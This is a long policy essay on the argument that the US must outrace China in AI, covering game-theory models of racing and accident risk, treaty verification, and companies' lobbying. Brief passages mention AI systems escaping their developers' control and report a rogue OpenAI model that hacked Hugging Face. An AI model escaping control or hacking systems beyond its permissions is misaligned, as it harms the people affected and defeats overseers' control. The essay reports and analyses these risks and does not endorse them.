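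Sheehan and Zhuang found that people outside the government were skeptical of Amodei's motives and doubted that a slowdown could work, but did not reject the idea outright. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy told them privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing. That is encouraging, although people who talk to researchers from a Washington think tank may not be typical. The suspicion is widespread. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans for and against a slowdown share the aim of containing China.

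### Whether China is racing to AGI

Several specialists doubt American companies' claim that China's government is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to boost the rest of the economy. Their AI+ Initiative promotes AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

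The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, mostly fits this reading. It prioritizes "embodied AI", such as robots. It also tells local governments to stop building data centers without regard to demand, according to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, and pushes companies to use shared cloud services. About 28% of Chinese companies use these services, compared with 60% in the United States. These measures look more like an effort to avoid waste than a race, although pooling computers also helps anyone who wants to train a very large model.

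Ó hÉigeartaigh challenged the race narrative in a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In The Wire China, he and Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, that the top leadership had never made it a national target, and that there was no sign of a state crash program. They argued that the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the threat of a Chinese AGI to justify it. The Jamestown Foundation, which follows Chinese politics, says skepticism about large models is the prevailing view among the Chinese elite, and quotes the CAC's chief engineer calling the models overhyped.

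Some of this may be out of date. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote a year before Kimi K3, and a party journal has warned of an intelligence explosion, so its writers evidently take the possibility seriously. Some of Chan's evidence also reflects what Chinese labs are able to do rather than what they intend. They build efficient models because they can't get enough chips, and DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break the chip blockade, an effort that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project. If China is holding back for lack of chips, it may stop once it has them.

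Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They expect the Chinese government to sign agreements and then cheat, because American courts would enforce the rules in the United States while the Communist Party would prevent their enforcement in China. They also argue that China gains whenever everyone else slows down, because it is behind. Their evidence is China's conduct under trade agreements and the record of Weimar Germany and the Soviet Union under arms treaties. This evidence justifies distrust, but it can't establish what China would do about a technology that its own officials fear.

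The two readings are compatible. A government with no interest in AGI, and no plan to catch up, could still let its companies use an American pause to do so. The race argument therefore depends less on China's aims than on how much Chinese companies would slow down if American ones did. They might slow somewhat even without an agreement, because they would have fewer new American models to distill, but nothing suggests that they would stop.

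### A game for two countries

Whether racing such a rival makes sense depends on what racing does to both countries. A simple game with invented numbers makes the disagreement clearer. Each country either races, developing AI as fast as it can without added safeguards, or holds back. Each cell shows the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
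| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the race is a prisoner's dilemma and China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Anyone who thinks the real payoffs look like this is right to dismiss promises to hold back, because each side gains by breaking them.

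Now suppose that racing can cause an accident that hurts everyone, such as a model that escapes control or helps someone engineer a pandemic. Each country that races adds ten percentage points to the chance of an accident, and each country loses 15 points if one happens. A country that races therefore lowers each country's expected score by 1.5 points, including its own.

| | China holds back | China races |
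|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| US races | 2.5, −1.5 | −1, −1 |

The United States now does better by holding back if China holds back (3 against 2.5), but still does better by racing if China races (−1 against −1.5). Each country wants to do what the other does, and the danger is that both race because neither trusts the other to hold back.

The game also shows how much trust is enough. Call the accident cost that each racer adds *a*, and the chance that China holds back *p*. Holding back costs the United States 1 point if China holds back and 2 points if China races, and it saves *a* points in either case. So it is the better choice when

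p > 2 − a

If *a* is 1.5, the United States should hold back when China is more likely than not to hold back too. If *a* is 1.2, the United States needs to be 80% sure that China will hold back. If *a* is below 1, the United States should race however sure it is of China's restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. If *a* is above 2, the United States should hold back even if China is certain to race.

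Much of the argument about racing is a disagreement about *a*, the risk from imperfect alignment. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system do what people intend. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put *a* low when he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), quotes him but puts *a* very high for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. It describes a race to build superintelligence before solving alignment as collective suicide. Nobody has measured *a*, and being sure that China will cheat does not show that *a* is small.

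Arbel and Tokson also argue that talk of a race can start one. Each government treats the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response. Scholars of international relations call this pattern the security dilemma. In the game, such talk lowers each side's estimate of *p*. Chinese state media argue for cooperation. In the Global Times, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) argues that naming a winner would not make shared risks disappear. That may well be true, but a country that is behind has reason to publish that argument whichever game it thinks it is playing.

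### *Racing to the Precipice*

The tables have only two players, and each is either cautious or not. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models any number of teams, each of which picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. This level is also the chance that the team's AI turns out safe. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* is enmity, so at *e* = 1 a team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

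If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each of *n* teams settles on

s = μ / (n × e), up to a maximum of 1.

A little more care makes a win safer, but with *n* teams, each wins only one time in *n*, so the benefit shrinks as the field grows. The greater the enmity between teams, the worse it is to lose the race. When μ and enmity (*e*) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls by half, two teams take no risk and five teams run a 60% risk.

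The model gives the race argument some support. When the teams do know one another's abilities, the leader's safety level is its margin in ability divided by *e*, so a team that is far ahead has room to be careful. Amodei wants a lead for a similar reason. But a lead makes people safer only if the leader uses it to take more care, which a government doesn't do if it refuses every safety rule to protect its lead.

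The competitors in the model are also teams rather than countries, and one country can have several. If China dropped out, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others would still have reason to cut corners on safety to beat one another. A law that bound them all could reduce that pressure without any agreement with China, though it would also shrink the American lead somewhat. The model assumes that a single winner takes everything, but Arbel and Tokson think that AI competition has no finish line. If they are right, falling behind would be less disastrous, and there is less reason to gamble on safety.

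### Whether speed makes a country safer

Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that a country that drops its safeguards becomes less secure even if it stays ahead. In the near term, it becomes more vulnerable to cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. In the medium term, models could guide small groups through designing and producing a biological weapon, which only a few state laboratories could once do. In the long term, competing developers may deploy AGI that nobody can control.

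This case has a gap when it comes to the first two dangers, because American rules don't bind Chinese developers, and anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model that is a few months behind. A rule on American models would mostly postpone those dangers. The delay has some value, since defenders can use the months to repair software. Some of the safeguards Abiri mentions also work whichever model an attacker uses. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can screen the sequences its customers request, and a law requiring this would not delay AI developers.

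Defenders of speed can accept that racing raises the risk of accidents and still argue that authoritarian control of advanced AI would be worse. An accident might never happen, and people might recover from one, but a government that already censors and closely monitors its citizens could use a decisive advantage in AI to make its rule permanent and extend it abroad. Vice President JD Vance has imagined Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, reports that in May 2026 Anthropic, which does worry about accidents, called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments and proposed locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Defenders of speed can also argue that a careless rival would create much of the accident risk whatever American developers did.

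This reply is serious, but whether it defeats a particular rule depends on how bad each outcome would be and how much the rule changes its probability. Suppose Chinese dominance would be half as bad as a catastrophic accident. A rule that lowers the chance of such an accident by two percentage points is then worth having unless it raises the chance of Chinese dominance by more than four points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the threshold is two points. A testing law that shortens an eight-month lead by less than a week is very unlikely to raise the chance of Chinese dominance by even two points, but a series of approvals that used up the whole lead could easily raise it by four.

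The reply also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful system will control it. If a system escapes its developers' control, it hardly matters that they are American. Fear of authoritarian AI is therefore a good reason to stay ahead of China, but it does little to justify skipping the work that keeps a system under control.

A large lead could itself be dangerous. Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, compares the American position to the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. He thinks Xi Jinping might strike first, most likely by asserting control over Taiwan's customs, which would also give him control of the island's chip industry. This is speculation about one man's thinking, and the precedent doesn't support it well, because the Soviet Union did not attack the United States during those four years. Still, the possibility counts against the assumption that each extra month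 of lead makes the leading country safer.

### What verification would have to show

If holding back is worthwhile only when the other side does the same, each government needs a way to check that the other is doing so. Dodge and Hochberg consider such checks almost impossible. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. They also doubt that anyone can inspect or cap computing time, model weights or engineering talent.

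Dodge and Hochberg are right that inspectors couldn't police every use of AI. A limit on the largest training runs would be easier to enforce. Inspectors would have to establish where each country keeps its large concentrations of advanced chips, whether anyone is using them for a run above the agreed size, and whether a significant number of chips are unaccounted for. Frontier data centers are hard to hide because they now draw about as much electricity as a large power station produces. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want strict export controls on physical chips and cloud access, and enforcing those would also require the United States to know who has the chips and who is using them. They concede that current enforcement has serious gaps, and a treaty would have the same problem.

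Counting chips would not be enough. Chinese labs are good at getting more out of less hardware, so a cap on computing power would have to fall over time or it would gradually stop limiting anything. Inspectors would also need to learn about models that a company uses internally and never releases. And each government would have to let inspectors see enough to catch a violation but not enough to copy a model.

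Verification would also have to catch cheating quickly, but how quickly depends on the size of the American lead. An eight-month lead would survive two months of undetected Chinese cheating, but a lead of a few weeks would not. The United States can therefore accept weaker verification while it is well ahead than it could if China caught up, which is a reason to negotiate early.

Neither government is close to such an arrangement. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence" and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Neither agreed to slow down, and Trump had said beforehand that he didn't want to. The channel can't verify a limit on training, but each government could learn from it whether the other promptly reports AI systems that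 escape its control. Neither has much evidence about that yet.

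## Which companies make the argument and what they ask for

In February 2025, eighteen months before Trump and Xi agreed on that dialogue, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Developers, think tanks, news publishers and business groups replied by the March deadline, according to Just Security. President Trump had already made American dominance in AI official policy, so anyone who wanted something from the plan had good reason to present their request as a way to stay ahead of China.

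The AI companies agreed that the United States was in the lead and that bad policy could end that lead, but some of their requests contradicted each other.

### The March 2025 submissions

OpenAI (2025) cited China in support of every proposal it made, more than 30 times by Transformer's count. It said the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. It also cited R1, a model DeepSeek had released in January, as evidence that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing".

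OpenAI first asked the federal government to preempt state rules on the security of frontier models. It gave SB 1047 as an example, although Newsom had vetoed that bill. State legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year, and OpenAI argued that state AI laws would benefit China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. Companies would be protected from the state rules only if they took part in a "purely voluntary and optional" partnership, in which federal agencies would test models and share intelligence about threats. OpenAI did not propose that a bad test result should stop a model's release.

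OpenAI is right about enforcement, because California would struggle to fine a company in Hangzhou whose model anyone can download. But OpenAI gave no estimate of how much time American companies would lose to such laws.

OpenAI also wanted the government to defend fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission. If Chinese developers had unlimited data and Americans lost fair use, OpenAI wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, whose writer discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, calls it absurd to suggest that America would immediately lose if companies had to pay for data. More than 400 Hollywood figures told the White House that AI companies could negotiate licenses like every other industry. OpenAI's argument treats having to pay for data as the same as losing access to it. Google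 made a more careful case in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), complaining that negotiations with rights holders are long and unpredictable. If training had to wait for them, that would be a real regulatory delay, though Google didn't say how long a delay it expected.

Google wrote of a "global AI competition" but discussed China directly only in a passage on patents, where it warned that foreign owners of wrongly granted patents could block American companies. It too asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models. It also asked that developers not be held responsible for what customers do with a model, a request that doesn't depend on competition with China. Google suggested that federal agencies develop voluntary evaluations for the most serious risks. It also suggested that other countries accept the results of tests a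 company does with its home government, so the company would have to satisfy one government instead of many.

*a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) summarizes what Andreessen Horowitz asked for. The firm wanted the federal government to lead in regulating AI models, while states would still police harmful conduct within their borders. It wanted regulators to punish harmful uses of AI, not regulate how models are developed. The paper presents DeepSeek's R1 as showing how failing to prioritize competitiveness might slow American developers and let other countries catch up. R1 is weak evidence against state safety laws, because it appeared four months after the veto of California's SB 1047, when no such law was holding American developers back.

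Meta's submission, which it shared with Platformer, was mostly about open-weight models. Meta argued that limits on exporting these models would remove the United States from the AI race and let companies like DeepSeek set the standard for everyone else. It also wanted Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, Meta urged federal agencies to use open models wherever possible, arguing that they were more secure and easier to customize. Open models may spread American standards, but they also give Chinese developers the same capabilities. Platformer points out that Meta did not mention that researchers had used its own open model, Llama, to build applications for the Chinese military.

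Anthropic (2025) started from the same premise but asked for more government involvement. It expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners as early as late 2026 or 2027, and wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or American, for dangers to national security. It wrote that the law should require developers to test for critical risks if evidence of them emerged. As evidence of danger, it reported that its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, and that R1 answered most questions about such weapons even when the person asking was plainly malicious.

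Platformer compared Anthropic to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter, because it had expressed its worries about AI risk in the language of national security. The comparison seems fair, and it means that Anthropic's submission is no better a guide to its private beliefs than OpenAI's. Anthropic also made requests that any developer would welcome. It asked the government to aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027 and to speed up permits, and warned that developers might otherwise move their work overseas.

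### Selling chips or withholding them

The companies disagree most directly over export controls. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has called them "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", as Transformer reports. A trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed tightening them. Anthropic told the White House that the same controls would help the United States "maintain a durable lead".

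Anthropic wanted to stop sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia released in 2024 for the Chinese market. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 at initial training but better at generating text. Developers now improve models partly by having them generate many attempts at a problem and rewarding the good ones, so a chip that generates text quickly is also useful for training. Anthropic also objected to a gap in the Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that sorted countries into three tiers and capped chip sales to the middle one. Buyers in that tier could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a review, and Anthropic feared that smugglers would use such orders to supply China.

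OpenAI took a position in between. It wanted to keep China cut off from advanced chips while moving more countries into the top tier and dropping the caps there. It explained this partly in terms of sales, describing the whole world except China and a few allies as the "Total Addressable Market". Google, itself a cloud provider, complained that the Diffusion Rule disproportionately burdened American cloud providers.

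Nvidia and Anthropic can both appeal to the race with China because they mean different things by winning. If winning means having better models than China, Anthropic's request follows, because the supply of chips probably affects the lead more than anything else the government controls. If it means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", as David Sacks puts it, Nvidia has a point, since a country that can't buy American chips may buy Chinese ones. Sacks also argues that cutting China off gives it a reason to build its own chips. The Chinese government is certainly trying to, though it might have tried anyway.

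A lawmaker who accepts that America must beat China still doesn't know whether to allow chip sales to China or whether to support safety rules. If winning means market share, a release delayed by safety rules does harm only if customers go elsewhere, and some may prefer a tested model.

### What the requests are worth

| Request | Who made it | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules in place of state rules on frontier models | OpenAI, Google, Andreessen Horowitz | Lower compliance costs and less legal risk |
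| Legal protection for training on copyrighted works | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Fewer license fees and lawsuits |
| No export controls on open models | Meta | More developers who build on its models |
| Freer chip exports | Nvidia | More customers |
| Stricter chip exports | Anthropic | Weaker Chinese competitors, with no chip sales to lose |
| Federal testing of powerful models | Anthropic | If testing became compulsory, rivals would pay for work it already does |
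| Faster permits for power and data centers | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Computing power sooner and more cheaply |

Andreessen Horowitz is fairly open about its interest. *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) states that the firm's funds hold investments in many AI developers, including open-source ones. The firm presents itself as the champion of "Little Tech", and Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that some startups have no lawyer on staff to deal with complicated rules. That is a good objection to a law that applies to everyone, but a poor one to a law like SB 1047, because any company rich enough to train a model that the bill covered can afford a lawyer.

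Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the case for sacrificing regulation persists because it suits companies that prefer freedom to accountability and politicians who prefer simple stories. This explanation fits OpenAI's and Google's requests for preemption better than it fits Anthropic, which cited the race when asking for more oversight. A critic could answer that Anthropic wants rules it can afford and its competitors can't, which would also be regulatory capture. We can't tell from the table whether that is true, because every request in it would benefit whoever made it.

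### Safety as an argument for fewer rules

Companies can also resist a law by pointing to what they already do for safety. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) uses a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's work on file-sharing networks and copyright. A company can design its product to fall outside a law, as Napster tried to, or it can try to change the law. Yew and Judge put encryption and synthetic training data in the first group, because companies have used both to argue that privacy rules don't apply to them. They put open model releases, safety evaluations and alignment techniques in the second group, which they compare to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a wildfire has nothing left to consume.

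In 2021 Google urged the European Union to leave open-source software out of its AI Act, arguing that such software was critical to innovation. The final law exempts much of it, though not in high-risk uses. In 2024 Dario Amodei wrote in Anthropic's response to SB 1047 that the "nascency" of the science of evaluating models was a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with the US government that August, while much of the industry was fighting a bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers.

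In their 2025 submissions, OpenAI and Google combined this approach with the race argument. They cited competition as the reason to remove state rules and offered voluntary testing as assurance that the public would lose little without them.

Yew and Judge say that these techniques aren't necessarily ineffective and that the companies' descriptions of them aren't necessarily misleading. Their paper is evidence about how companies use safety work in politics, and it leaves open whether the work is good. Companies with excellent evaluations and companies with worthless ones could both cite them against a law. A better way to tell these companies apart is to see whether those that call a mandate premature will accept one later. Anthropic at least named a condition in 2025, when it wrote that evidence of critical risks should lead to required testing.

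By the summer of 2026 the companies were arguing for open models on safety grounds. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft posted in August, is dated July 24, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. More than 200 companies and organizations signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. Anthropic did not sign. The letter does not mention China, but the signers asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

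The signers argued that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety, because outsiders can examine an open model for flaws, while a closed one can fail without anyone outside the company noticing. They conceded that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them. WDEZ reports that Hugging Face recently had to use a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI model that had hacked it, because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. The incident supports part of the signers' case by showing that defenders need capable models they can use freely. But attackers can use the same models, and the letter includes no estimate of which side would gain more.

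The signers also defended distillation, and asked for narrow laws against its abuse instead of "sweeping restrictions". Anthropic wants a crackdown on Chinese labs that distill its models. Meta, by contrast, had just distilled one of its own. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), it trained its new Glimmer models on the output of a larger proprietary model, Muse Spark. In an essay that August, Zuckerberg did name China. He wrote that American developers were at a disadvantage against Chinese ones in areas including training data, and that policy should lower the barriers. Meta had made a similar request in 2025.

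### Evidence of sincerity

If a company profits from everything it asks for, you can't tell from its requests whether it believes its own argument. Better evidence would be if it stuck to the argument when that cost it money or when circumstances changed, or made it in private to people who had nothing to offer.

Meta has been fairly consistent in making this argument. In a 2024 filing to the Commerce Department, summarized in The Decoder's *Meta continues to advocate for open source AI*, it warned that restricting open models would let other countries take the lead. That November, it wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that a global open-source standard was likely to emerge whether or not the United States took part, and that America should want its own models to prevail over China's. Platformer complains that OpenAI and Meta used DeepSeek to justify policies they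 had wanted before anyone had heard of it. That is accurate, but it also shows that Meta didn't invent the argument to exploit DeepSeek's R1 model.

Meta's products follow its argument for open models less consistently than its filings do. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that some of Meta's largest new models would stay proprietary, and called the approach a hedge. If open American models are essential to beating China, Meta is holding back the ones that would help most. It may think smaller open models are enough to set a standard, but keeping the largest ones proprietary would also make it more money. Zuckerberg's view of China has also shifted. Two years before he warned senators about Chinese competitors, he went jogging around Tiananmen Square, in what Transformer calls a stunt to court the Chinese government.

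OpenAI has consistently invoked international competition, but it has drawn different policy conclusions from it. OpenAI (2025) told the White House in October 2025 that electricity was a "strategic asset" underpinning the American advantage in AI, and asked for more of it. In May 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, an Illinois bill that would require safety reports from AI labs, much as laws in California and New York do. Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who had signed the 2025 submission, said that if enough big states agreed on such rules, they would create a national standard in practice. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reports that he also proposed a global system for governing AI that could include China.

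This is consistent with the 2025 submission if OpenAI's objection was to conflicting or heavy rules, since SB 315 is neither. But OpenAI had also argued that state laws help China because they are hard to enforce against Chinese companies, which would be true even if all fifty states passed the same law. Either OpenAI no longer thinks this matters much, or it thinks a reporting requirement takes too little time to affect the race. The second view is probably correct, and supporters of such laws had held it all along.

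Anthropic has consistently asked for strict chip controls. It did so in March 2025, in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* when the finished plan came out that July, and in May 2026. Amodei repeated the request that September, even while calling for a slower pace of development. This consistency is less impressive because the controls have never been against Anthropic's interest.

In early 2026, Anthropic put its business at risk by balking at the Trump administration's plans to use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI quickly made a deal to replace it at the Pentagon, days after Altman publicly supported Anthropic's position, according to The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* (2026). The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on March 26 a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in the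 dispute, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* recounts. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will risk government business over a principle, but weaker evidence that it believes the race argument, because the principle was about how the American government may use AI. A company that thought only about beating China might well have given the Pentagon what it wanted.

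NonZero Newsletter, which is critical of Silicon Valley's hawkishness on China, describes Amodei's hawkishness as more ideological and less opportunistic than Altman's. The public record tends to support this view, but it is one observer's impression of their motives.

The best-known private statement of the argument is Sam Altman's. From 2017 on, he repeatedly told US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project," according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who interviewed more than a hundred people. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* reports that when officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project (Kanchwala 2026, *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*). Altman may have been exaggerating China's national AI plan, which was published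 in July 2017, but that plan was public and aimed to build up an industry, not to rush to human-level AI.

Speaking in private adds little to Altman's credibility here, because he was asking the government for billions of dollars and had as much reason to exaggerate as he would in front of a Senate committee. He was also asking for money, not relief from a safety rule, so the episode is more relevant to his credibility about China than to the race argument itself.

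The same investigation describes an internal discussion that would be more damaging if the account is right. After a policy adviser, Page Hedley, presented ways to avoid an international AI arms race, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reportedly suggested that the company could enrich itself by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another. A company that feared Chinese AI above all would probably not have considered inviting China to bid. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reports that OpenAI called this description of the discussions "ridiculous", while former employees stood by it. The denial does not cover what Altman told the intelligence officials.

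## How the argument reaches decision-makers

The public knows about Altman's talks with intelligence officials only because reporters uncovered them. The race argument is easier to track when companies make it in hearings, written comments, advertisements and election campaigns.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned the industry's hold on academic research, and nine mentioned its control over what policymakers know. Seven each mentioned policymakers' deference to people with high status and the industry's influence on the media.

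The race argument works partly by setting the agenda. A committee that begins by asking how to beat China will probably see a safety rule as an obstacle before it hears any evidence about the rule.

The counts show how often experts mentioned a channel, which may have little to do with how much influence it has. Lobbying is easy to notice, but a private phone call, like those to President Trump in May 2026, may leave no public record. Interviews also can't establish what a law would have looked like without the industry's involvement. These interviews took place before the first big AI super PAC existed.

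### Hearings and written comments

On May 8, 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. All four companies would profit from a faster build-out of AI. When Senator Ted Cruz, the chairman, asked about requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model, Altman said it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier, he had suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. He may have sincerely changed his mind, but the change also matched shifts in Washington's mood and his company's interests.

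Testifying takes little more than preparation and an executive's time. The committee picks the witnesses, though, so a hearing often amplifies what the chairman already thinks. The testimony goes into a public record that senators can quote when they later write or oppose a bill. The law against lying to Congress hardly restrains a witness who is predicting what China will do.

Executives' testimony can also help their companies sell products. According to Transformer, Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. Wang was arguing for faster military adoption of AI, which doesn't require dropping any safety rule.

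Anyone can submit written comments, such as the companies' March 2025 submissions to the White House, and doing so takes only the writers' time. The readers are mostly agency staff, who need detailed proposals more than slogans. There is some evidence that such comments work. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules and found that business commenters, but not others, influenced the final text.

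Agencies have to respond to significant comments on formal rules. But when the White House collected ideas for its AI Action Plan in 2025, it could ignore any it didn't like. The plan discouraged state AI regulation, as several companies had asked, but some of the officials responsible had come from the industry and may have wanted that anyway.

### Trade associations

Companies can oppose a bill through a trade association without signing their own names. Members pay dues, and the association's staff talk to legislators and publish papers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, for example, published the September 2021 paper against the House antitrust bills. According to the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023), the association argued that one bill would severely restrict mergers by American companies but leave foreign rivals alone. This is a genuine argument about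 international competition because it depends on the bill treating American and foreign companies differently, which a legislator could check by reading the bill.

Many of the association's other objections, such as harm to cybersecurity, would have applied even without a foreign competitor. Presenting them all as national security concerns made the paper relevant to legislators who had no interest in antitrust. The former security officials who wrote a similar letter gave the argument an authority that a lobbyist lacks, at least until their ties to Big Tech became public.

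### Advertising

On January 21, 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A QR code below the text linked to a letter about China's growing abilities, with a five-point plan for winning.

Wang aimed the advertisement at Trump and the people around him, since most of the newspaper's readers could not act on a five-point plan. Unlike a private letter, the advertisement let them know that everyone else had seen it too. Wang did not name a rule for Trump to drop in the headline, so he was promoting the belief in a race more than the argument that the race is a reason to drop safety rules. It is impossible to tell whether the advertisement changed anything, because Trump was already committed to American dominance in AI and had revoked Biden's executive order on AI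 the day before.

The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 warning that the United States was in an AI race with China and had to "protect America's competitive edge". Responsible Statecraft reports that the group's advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The publication puts Meta's spending on the group at more than $85 million before Trump returned to office, but doesn't break that sum down by year or topic.

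Doug Kelly, who runs the group, said that rushing into a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and give China a chance to surge ahead. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation, Kelly said that Chinese propagandists were trying to stop Americans from building data centers and that lawmakers like Sanders were falling for it.

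Such advertisements can reach a legislator in two ways. Voters may see them and write to the legislator, or the legislator may see them and expect voters to write, which can happen even if the advertisements persuade nobody. The name "American Edge Project" at the end of an advertisement also helps, because viewers can't tell from it that Meta paid for the advertisement.

### Officials from the industry

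Some White House officials already had ties to the AI industry, so companies may not have needed to persuade them. David Sacks, Trump's first AI czar, had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser and a likely reader of Wang's advertisement, had been a managing director at Scale AI, the company that placed it.

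When DeepSeek released R1, Sacks said Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order because it "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Sacks was making the race argument as a government official. An official in his position can change far more than a witness at a hearing, because officials draft orders and decide who gets a meeting.

The cost to the industry is hard to estimate in dollars. A company loses an employee and may gain someone in government who understands the technology. The government needs such people, and it can't easily find experts on frontier models who have never worked with the companies that make them. Presidents tend to appoint people who share their views, so Sacks's appointment may have been more a result of Trump's dislike of regulation than a cause of it.

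People worried about AI risk have used the same channel. Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, helped bring about the export controls under Biden, as did Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who had worked at a Georgetown research center. Transformer reports that its own main funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy, also funded that center and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and agencies.

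The argument also reaches decision-makers through people who have left government roles. After the National Security Commission on AI closed in 2021, Schmidt continued its work through a privately funded group, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with much the same leadership. The AI Now Institute notes that this group recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance" without clearly defining them. A legislator could easily have mistaken the group's advice for the official commission's.

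Donors can buy goodwill more directly. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Altman personally each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. The fund raised $239 million, so each gift was about 0.4% of the total. That may be too little to buy a policy, but a company might have worried about being left out if its competitors gave and it didn't.

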